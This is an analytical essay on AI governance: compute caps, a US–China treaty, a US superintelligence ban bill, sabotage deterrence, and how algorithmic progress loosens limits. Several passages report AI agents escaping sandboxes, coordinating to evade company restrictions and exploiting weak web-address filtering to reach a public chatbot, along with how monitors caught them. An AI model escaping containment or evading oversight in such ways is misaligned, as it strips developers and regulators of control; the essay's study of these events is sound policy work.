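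Later stages may become quicker to build. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the work of verification comes at the beginning, and that once researchers have good specifications and methods they can reuse them with little extra effort. Faster proof-writing also helps. But installation may take most of the time, as it seems to have done after HACMS. If the licensed chips took five years to reach the data centres instead of three, they would arrive in year six, after the danger, and both versions would fail at the second stage.

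### Chips that already exist

The licensed chips might delay developers by only two years, because those with enough older chips wouldn't have to use the new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that malicious users couldn't misuse a freely available AGI if doing so violated the rules of the hardware it "must run on", but this holds only if the AGI can't run on the older chips.

The share of old chips in the world's total computing power is a poor measure of this problem. If computing power doubled every year and all new chips had the controls, the old ones would make up only a quarter of the total after two years, but most of them would still work. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so a stock of chips too small to be dangerous today may become dangerous later.

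The example's two versions correspond to different stocks. Suppose that when the controls take effect in year four, a determined developer could collect enough old chips to supply a fraction *f* of the computing power that dangerous AI requires. If that requirement halves every year, the old chips will be sufficient after

$$\log_2\frac{1}{f}\ \text{years}.$$

This takes three years if *f* is 1/8, so the danger arrives in year seven and the sequence stalls. If *f* is 1/32, it takes five years, and the gatekeepers are ready in time. Governments could therefore make the second version work by securing three-quarters of the old chips the developer might have used. If the requirement fell faster, they would have to secure more.

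Engineers could try to add controls to old chips through software updates, but owners who wanted to avoid the limits would refuse the updates or remove them. HACMS retrofitted existing vehicles successfully because their owners wanted the protection. An AI developer who wants to break a limit is in the red team's position and also has the chip on site. The practical alternatives are to buy old chips back, wait for them to wear out, or track them through counts and inspections, which don't depend on any verified system.

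The new chips also depend on governments. A manufacturer has little reason to sell chips that block some of its customers' work unless its competitors have to do the same, and a country that makes its own chips can leave the controls out. Once a government has imposed a limit, verified parts could make it harder to evade, and the simplest parts could do so years before a gatekeeper is ready. But governments would still have to use ordinary means to introduce the licensing requirement and find unlicensed chips.

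## The view that treaties, chip controls and laws must come first

A government can slow AI development without knowing whether any particular AI is safe. It needs to be able to notice when somebody starts training a very large model and to stop them. If inspectors, courts and chip makers can do that, the fourth premise of the circularity charge is false, and a slowdown can begin before any verified system exists.

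Inspectors already do similar work in the nuclear industry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear facilities around the world with more than 1,400 cameras. Enriching uranium takes large and unusual equipment, and so does training frontier AI with present methods. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes about 90% of those chips. A single H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city.

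### Closing the gates

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposed a worldwide limit on the computation put into any AI model. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and, like Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. His "gate" is the threshold beyond which general-purpose AI would surpass people at most intellectual tasks. He would keep AI below it until people judge stronger systems safe enough, preferably with a proof. He accepts that this would delay some medical advances, but people could still have them eventually, whereas nobody could take back a superhuman AI that had escaped control.

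He would limit computation because it is a fair guide to capability, auditors can count it, and it depends on scarce hardware. In 2023 he left the limit open but suggested it might be near 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. OpenAI used about that many for GPT-4. By 2025 he had expanded the plan into a long online essay. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a starting limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in its section "How to not build AGI", more than anyone had used at the time. A second limit would restrict how fast a finished AI can run to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the full output of 100,000 H100 chips, because people can't supervise a system that works far faster than they do.

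Developers would have to count everything that went into a model. If they trained a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training would count too. Aguirre's example of how to introduce the limits, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, has four steps:

1. The US government asks every company that operates in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any training run above the limit. It urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
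2. Within about a year, developers have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chip makers have to ensure that large clusters keep working only while a remote custodian, at first probably the chip maker itself, renews their permission.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the IAEA. Members restrict chip sales to countries that stay out.
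4. The chips begin reporting to the agency as well, and the limit becomes law in the member countries. The agency can lower it if algorithms improve, or raise it if that is safe, for instance once developers can offer provable guarantees.

Proof is used only at the last step, as a reason to relax the limit. Before that, the custodians only have to count operations and compare the total with what developers have registered. The first step also addresses part of the trust problem in Dalrymple's model, because the United States would commit to a pause that it could end if its rivals kept racing.

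Aguirre expected the limit to help projects such as Dalrymple's. AI built from many separate parts that people can inspect takes more work than one enormous network and may be less powerful, so developers have little reason to choose it while the enormous network is still an option. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he also asks the US government to fund formal verification on the scale of the Apollo programme, so that engineers can prove, for example, that an AI has a working off-switch.

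Regulation takes time; the EU's AI Act, for example, came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. As a faster measure, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe, which would give companies a financial reason to pay for safety proofs. But the threat of a lawsuit would do little to deter a company that expects either to dominate the world economy or to go bankrupt, and Aguirre agrees that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale disasters.

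He thinks current chips already have the features a first version needs, so checking compliance would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate. Such checks may be enough to control ordinary businesses, but a government with a secret project could tamper with its chips.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues rely much less on the chips and much more on inspectors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to cause human extinction. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer might take a couple of years if only those two countries stopped. So they have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that nearly every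 other country would be persuaded or pressured to join.

The treaty would sort training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to disclose its code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must approve the run in writing before it starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
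- Developers may go on training models that already exist, but only up to a further 10²³ FLOP.

The ban starts at a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, partly because developers have published many of them and can't withdraw them. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because no one can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. A technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

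### Finding the chips and watching them

Governments would have to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is low for frontier AI because it is based on how long a cluster needs to finish an illegal run. The times below assume that the chips work at half their top speed in a low-precision format.

| Cluster size (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments register such clusters |
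|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Governments would therefore find most clusters before anyone could use them to finish an illegal run. The largest could finish one on the first day, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. The plan is weakest on small clusters. The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster of more than 16 chips, but Scher and colleagues expect the smallest to take until the second year.

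Investigators would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity use, interviews and tips from informers. They would also have to monitor the black market, since smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher and colleagues say investigators must find old chips as well as track new ones.

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared jobs to check whether the results match. They could also make use of the fact that training an AI requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. An operator whose chips have only slow cables can serve customers with an existing model but can't easily train a new one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on the chips themselves would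 take two to five years to develop, and they wouldn't delay the treaty until those controls are ready.

If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner has to switch it off. This is expensive, but enforcement never depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, because an inspector doesn't need a world model or a proof to confirm that a machine is off.

Either government could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, which weakens the right to inspect in the two countries that matter most. A veto would still look suspicious, and each country would keep using its own spies and satellites.

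### Research, breaches and the way out

Counting chips isn't enough if each chip keeps getting more useful. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced it about sevenfold. So the treaty would also restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specific applications would remain legal.

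To enforce the limits on research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this practical. They dislike restricting research, but see no way to stop progress by limiting hardware alone. They acknowledge that a small group with a new idea and ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

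A country that suspected a breach would raise it with the other side, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, without the council's permission. It would have to limit them to stopping the dangerous project and explain them in public, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

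A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first, and it would remain a target if it then tried to build superintelligence. Those terms might work on a small country. The United States and China probably would not hand over their chips while leaving, so Scher and colleagues suggest the two could install kill switches in each other's data centres beforehand.

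The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The conditions for lifting them might include years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement among experts about which methods work, protection against misuse, and a single AI project under international monitoring. The conference version of the paper by Scher and colleagues mentions a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

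Scher and colleagues believed that their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, though the political will was missing. They focused on training new models because, in August 2025, existing ones didn't clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Since then, AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests. A treaty signed now would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive monitoring.

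### A ban in American law

A country could also start by restricting its own developers. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and temporarily pause advanced AI development. They published it later that month, with support from employees of several AI companies.

Sanders and Casar explain in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what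 the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

This is a simple answer to the question of who would enforce a slowdown. Companies in the United States obey most laws most of the time, and an executive who might go to prison has a strong reason to obey this one. The sponsors also argue that the companies had already accepted the principle. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

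But the agency would need its own means of finding violations. In July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A regulator that relied on companies' reports would have learned about it even later.

The bill's definition could also cause trouble. It covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could argue that today's best models already meet the first test, and a company could dispute that for years. A computing threshold is a cruder measure of danger, but a court could apply it quickly. An agency could not safely wait for an AI to meet the second test, because by then the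 agency might be unable to destroy it.

The bill hasn't become law. When the sponsors published it, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it did pass, the six-month estimate from Scher and colleagues suggests it would gain little time unless China stopped too. It would be more useful for implementing a treaty in the United States, since any treaty needs national laws to bind private companies.

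### Sabotage without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries might restrain one another without signing anything. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack because they wouldn't survive the retaliation. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that the great powers are therefore already in this position.

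The motive is plausible. Aguirre wrote in 2023 that a government would see a rival's obedient superhuman AI as a threat to its existence and would want to seize or destroy it. A country that expected this reaction might hold its own companies back. Unlike a treaty, this kind of deterrence doesn't require trust, and it could work even while the two governments were barely speaking.

The main objection is that a country has to recognise the dangerous project in time. A nuclear missile launch is easy to detect, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. As an invented example, suppose a rival has 100 large data centres and is using one for a dangerous project. Suppose also that intelligence analysts recognise such a project 95% of the time and wrongly suspect a harmless site 5% of the time. On average, they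 will suspect about six sites, about five of them harmless.

A country that can rely only on sabotage must then attack sites that are probably harmless or risk letting the dangerous one continue. Either mistake could be disastrous, and the first could start a war. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could visit all six sites if the council approved. The treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

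Sabotage is also a bad way to protect the people building a gatekeeper. If they need very capable AI to write the world model, as Kolly and Segerie thought, their project will look much like a bid for dominance to foreign intelligence agencies. To avoid being sabotaged, they would have to show a rival government what they were doing, which would bring the two governments close to an inspection agreement.

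### How the routes compare

| Route | What it limits | Who checks | What happens on a breach | Does enforcement need a verified AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the gates | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Chip makers, national regulators and later an international agency | Chips lose permission to run, and the law applies penalties | No, though proof could justify a higher limit |
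| US–China treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored clusters and some research | Inspectors and both countries' intelligence agencies | More monitoring, then sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | A new federal agency | Prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies | No |
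| Deterrence by sabotage | Whatever a rival finds threatening | The rival's intelligence agencies | Cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres | No |

None of the four routes needs a verified AI to enforce it, so the fourth premise is wrong about what is possible. Someone could still argue the weaker claim that these routes would fail in practice and only a verified system would succeed. That prediction needs evidence about how governments behave.

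The treaty and the gate closure would also leave researchers with tools to build a gatekeeper. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, including those that now write long machine-checked proofs. The draft's list of restricted research doesn't obviously cover formal verification. Aguirre's limit is looser than the treaty's. The American bill is harder to judge, because the sponsors' summary doesn't mention an exemption for safety projects during the pause.

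A verified system might be most valuable when governments want to end the restrictions. Under the treaty, the United States and China would both have to agree that a new AI was safe enough to train. With a proof certificate, neither would have to rely on the other's experts. They would still have to agree on the world model and the specification, but they would have years to argue about them.

### Surveillance and the concentration of power

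This monitoring would give governments a great deal of power. Whoever grants chips permission to run could also withhold it from a political opponent or a foreign competitor. The treaty adds interviews with scientists and a register of the world's large AI clusters, and puts two governments in charge of both. Other members could recommend changes, but only the council could adopt them.

Aguirre replies that his plan would affect only a few large companies and fairly big clusters. The custodian would see how much computation a cluster performs but not its data or models, and outsiders could inspect the monitoring software to confirm this. Permission could require signatures from several parties, so that no single government controlled it. He concedes in Keep the Future Human that the arrangement resembles nationalising computation, but considers it much safer than a merger between governments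 and the leading AI companies, which would put the most powerful AI itself under state control.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse parts of their treaty, and propose to define the inspectors' powers narrowly, publish what the inspectors do and require several countries to share control. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they expect between one and ten people to control it, with little public oversight and perhaps no way to remove them. Sanders similarly argues that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" shouldn't decide humanity's future.

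That reply is strong if superintelligence is the likely alternative. For someone who thinks it's a long way off, the treaty would bring decades of surveillance for very little benefit. Even on the authors' assumptions, the comparison with an unrestrained race doesn't show that this treaty is the least intrusive one that would work. Aguirre's version requires much less information but depends more on chips that a determined government might defeat.

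The two kinds of intrusion also trade off. If research continued freely and the computation needed for a dangerous AI kept falling by two-thirds each year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink at the same rate. After three years it would be below a single H100, and eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their treaty would avoid that monitoring by restricting what a few thousand scientists may study.

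## Could interim limits hold for long enough?

Treaties, laws and chip controls can begin without a verified AI, but they would have to last until one is ready. That would take at least a year by Kolly and Segerie's estimate, and 10 years, or at most 15, by Dalrymple's. In 2026 the US government and several companies restricted frontier AI without a verified system. The longest restriction with a known end lasted 19 days.

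### What governments and companies stopped in 2026

| Limit | In force | What it stopped | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | Access to two finished models | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's first pause | From 18 August (two weeks) | Some reinforcement learning | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September to 1 October (11 days) | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI |
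| EU enforcement powers | Since 2 August | Nothing yet | Developers that sell in the EU |
| White House accord | Since 29 September | Nothing | Six American companies |

The June case is good evidence that a government can act quickly. The US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what companies sell abroad, so Congress didn't have to pass anything. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

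But a slowdown has to stop developers from training their next models, and withdrawing a finished model doesn't do that. A withdrawal is also much easier to check than a halt to training. An official can find out whether a public product is still available by trying to use it, while a training run takes place inside a company's own data centre.

OpenAI's pauses included training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company stopped frontier training work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment where developers test AI. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning.

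*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes another agent's escape on 20 September. The agent was supposed to be looking up information, but it exploited weak filtering in the system that translates web addresses and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover a far larger escape. This time it stopped training, evaluating and running its newest models with tools, and it abandoned the training run involved. ChatGPT stayed available throughout.

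Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that OpenAI's security upgrades since July were not good enough. OpenAI had ended its first pause on its own judgement, and less than three weeks later it had to stop again. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so the company again set the condition and decided when it had met it. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. This was a real commercial sacrifice, but no outsider could have required it.

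A rival would also have had difficulty knowing when the pause was over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the end date as 1 October. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried the company's announcement that it had resumed on 23 October. A rival holding back in return could have waited those three weeks for a company that had already restarted.

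As far as anyone can tell, no competitor was waiting. Earlier in September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought it might be difficult to get those laboratories to agree. Anthropic took some similar steps because of its own accidents. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes. The company then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, suspended non-essential training, and froze the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments.

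These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop within days and start again without obvious lasting damage. By late November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 and had a stronger model internally. A pause that does so little damage is easy to repeat, but it is weak evidence that the same company would give up most of its returns for ten years.

Signatories of the White House accord promise even less. Their commitments include internal monitoring, external reviews and board oversight, none of them legally binding, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Within days of the signing, President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

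European law is the only entry in the table designed to last for years and to cover every developer in a large market. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of annual revenue. It has used these powers cautiously. OpenAI disclosed its main breach in July, and the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. On 6 December it was still assessing their replies and had not opened a formal investigation, though it may do so this month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

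A legal doubt probably matters more than the delay. The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such testing. If it doesn't, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but not what they train and use internally, and the most dangerous models will probably be kept inside the company that made them for their first months.

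### A small yearly risk over ten years

Suppose an agreement has the same chance *h* of collapsing in each year. Its chance of surviving *T* years is

$$(1-h)^T.$$

The risks in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured one for an AI agreement.

| Risk of collapse each year | Survives 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 86% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 46% |
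| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 21% |

Even with just a 5% risk of collapse each year, an agreement between rivals would have only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk can't be much above 1%. Any ten-year period includes at least two American presidential elections, and each could bring in a president who wants to leave.

Finishing the work sooner can help more than making the limits more durable. If the limits have a 10% risk of failing each year, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Halving the yearly risk through diplomacy would raise that chance to 60%. If engineers finished in three years instead of ten, the chance of the limits lasting long enough would be 73%, even if the yearly risk stayed at 10%. So if AI can speed up modelling and specification as well as proofs, this may be its most useful contribution to a slowdown.

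The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the yearly risk as known. If an agreement is equally likely to be sturdy, with a yearly risk of 2%, or fragile, with a yearly risk of 18%, the average is still 10%. But the chance of lasting ten years rises to 48%, because failures are concentrated among the fragile agreements. An agreement that has survived five years has a 71% chance of being sturdy.

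An agreement that collapses early could still be useful. If the chance of collapse is a steady 10% a year, an agreement planned for ten years lasts 5.9 full years on average, and researchers could do a lot in that time. But the benefit would be smaller if developers spent those years stockpiling chips and ideas, because they might then make up the delayed progress quickly once the limits ended.

The yearly risk would probably change over time. It should fall as inspectors get better with practice and governments get used to the rules. But every improvement in AI algorithms makes a limit on computing power less effective.

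### How better algorithms loosen a limit

Aguirre's proposal and the draft treaty both limit the number of operations developers may use to train a model. That number doesn't change, but what developers can do with it does. If better methods double the efficiency of training every *d* years, then after *t* years a developer who obeys a limit of *C* operations can train a model that would originally have taken

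$$C\times 2^{t/d}$$

operations. To keep the most capable legal model where it was, regulators would have to lower the limit to *C* × 2^(−*t*/*d*).

Scher and colleagues cite research estimating that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months (ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years). The estimate dates from before 2026, when AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research, so the table also includes a rate twice as fast. The third rate is slower, for comparison.

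| Doubling time of efficiency (illustrative) | Gain after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Time until 10²⁴ operations do the work of 10²⁷ today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times | 1,000 times | 10 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 27 times | 59,000 times | 6.3 years |
| 3.8 months | 9 times | 729 times | 3.5 billion times | 3.1 years |

The ten-year figures are extrapolated far beyond a short trend, and the last one is hard to believe. The final column is more useful because it compares the treaty's limit with Aguirre's. If efficiency kept improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could stay within the treaty and still reach Aguirre's level in a little over six years. This would barely weaken a one-year pause, but it would make a fixed limit almost meaningless over ten years.

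Both plans allow officials to lower the limit. To do that well, officials need to know how fast algorithms are improving, but the companies they regulate hold much of the evidence.

A limit on the size of training runs may itself slow algorithmic progress. Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small training runs and more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network at a time, might multiply efficiency by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A limit that forced developers back to smaller runs would take away some of the gains they already have and keep them from finding methods that work only at sizes nobody has tried. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) says algorithmic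 progress might be much slower if training runs couldn't grow.

That would help a treaty, but the effect may be small. Davidson himself notes that METR, in its work at Anthropic, saw no bottleneck ahead. He has since concluded that scale dependence would probably slow self-improving AI only slightly, given how he thinks companies measure their progress.

### A sharp break in OpenAI's figures

In November 2026 outsiders got an unusual look at how quickly one company's training was improving. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Researchers measure a model's errors as "loss", where lower is better. They often report perplexity instead, and loss is its logarithm. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure what comes next as someone choosing between four equally likely options.

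In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code it had kept out of training. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from a single process, prediction, and that safety standards across the industry should refer to it. He accepted that the figures would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood.

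*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 published models. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in about seven and a half weeks as it used to make in a year.

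The implications for a limit on computing power depend on what caused the improvement. If it came from better methods, developers under a limit could still have made it, and the limit would have become less effective much faster than the older estimate suggests. If it came from using many more chips, the limit would have prevented it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how much computation went into each model as well as how well it predicts.

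In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) makes a good case that the break came from a mixture of accumulated research and available chips. gw starts from the common view that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. The company then fixed the problem at about the time of the break. OpenAI's president had described one model from that period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research accumulated while the chips for larger runs were already there, and the company then used both within a few months. gw doesn't insist that this is true, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

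If gw is right, the break doesn't show that algorithms now improve seven times as fast, and a treaty's computing limit is safer than it looks. But by the same account, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved for two years, for reasons unrelated to safety, and then improved very quickly. If the treaty collapsed, developers with years of unused research might do the same.

The data may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. The change in how text is divided came long before 2026, so it can't easily account for a break in February of that year.

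### Limiting loss instead of computation

Pachocki wanted to use the figures to set limits as well as to inform people. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Altman has said he hopes the field can agree on such limits.

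A limit on loss would deal with part of the algorithm problem. Better pretraining methods lower the loss, so the limit would account for them automatically, which a limit on operations doesn't do. Officials wouldn't need to estimate a doubling time.

The drawback of limiting pretraining loss is that models keep improving after pretraining, partly through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss would have treated the two models as equals. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also have close pretraining scores, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

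Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing his own company's curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. Developers who couldn't improve pretraining would have a reason to push reinforcement learning further, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the time to look for better training methods.

Regulators have made this kind of mistake before. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that progress comes from ever larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by those reasoning models. Caputo also mentioned growing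 evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling, but OpenAI's 2026 figures suggest that any such stall is over. A lawmaker who took Caputo's warning too literally and stopped monitoring pretraining would have missed that recovery.

| How a model becomes more capable | Does a limit on training operations restrict it? | Does a limit on loss restrict it? |
|---|---|---|
| More computation in pretraining | Yes | Yes |
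| Better pretraining methods | No | Yes |
| More reinforcement learning | Yes, if the limit counts it | No |
| More reasoning before each answer | No | No |

The two limits would work better together than alone. Aguirre's separate limit on how fast a finished AI may run would cover some of the last row. Regulators could also test capabilities directly, which would cover every row, but they would learn the result only after somebody had trained the model.

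Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they use different data and divide text differently. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's own trend. That would be enough for voluntary limits, but a treaty would need inspectors to run the test themselves. Otherwise a developer could make a model look weaker by testing it on material unlike its training data.

### Research leaves fewer traces than chips

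The draft treaty's restrictions on research are meant to prevent the advances that would loosen its limits. If the restrictions worked perfectly, the doubling time would become infinite and the number in the treaty would never need to change. Scher and colleagues would use whistleblowers and interviews to check compliance.

An idea for training a network is much easier to hide than a data centre, because it can fit on a page and researchers can share it in conversation. Inspectors can count chips without knowing anyone's intentions, but they have to interpret research, because an experiment that makes a proof-writing AI cheaper to train may do the same for a general AI.

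METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to interpret the evidence, even when the company cooperates. METR says much of what its staff saw, and later had to leave out, had more than one plausible meaning. Its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. They were asking how much AI had sped up the company's research, which is a fairly simple question. A treaty inspector would have to answer harder ones, in the laboratory of a government that might be hiding something, and then convince a rival government. An inspector's report would also be hard to publish in full, as METR's was, because readers might learn how to repeat a breach from the details that proved it.

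The growing use of AI in research makes secret projects even harder to detect. Interviews and whistleblowers work because a secret project needs many people, and one of them may talk. If a dozen researchers can direct thousands of AI agents, there are far fewer people to interview and fewer whose conscience might lead them to report the project.

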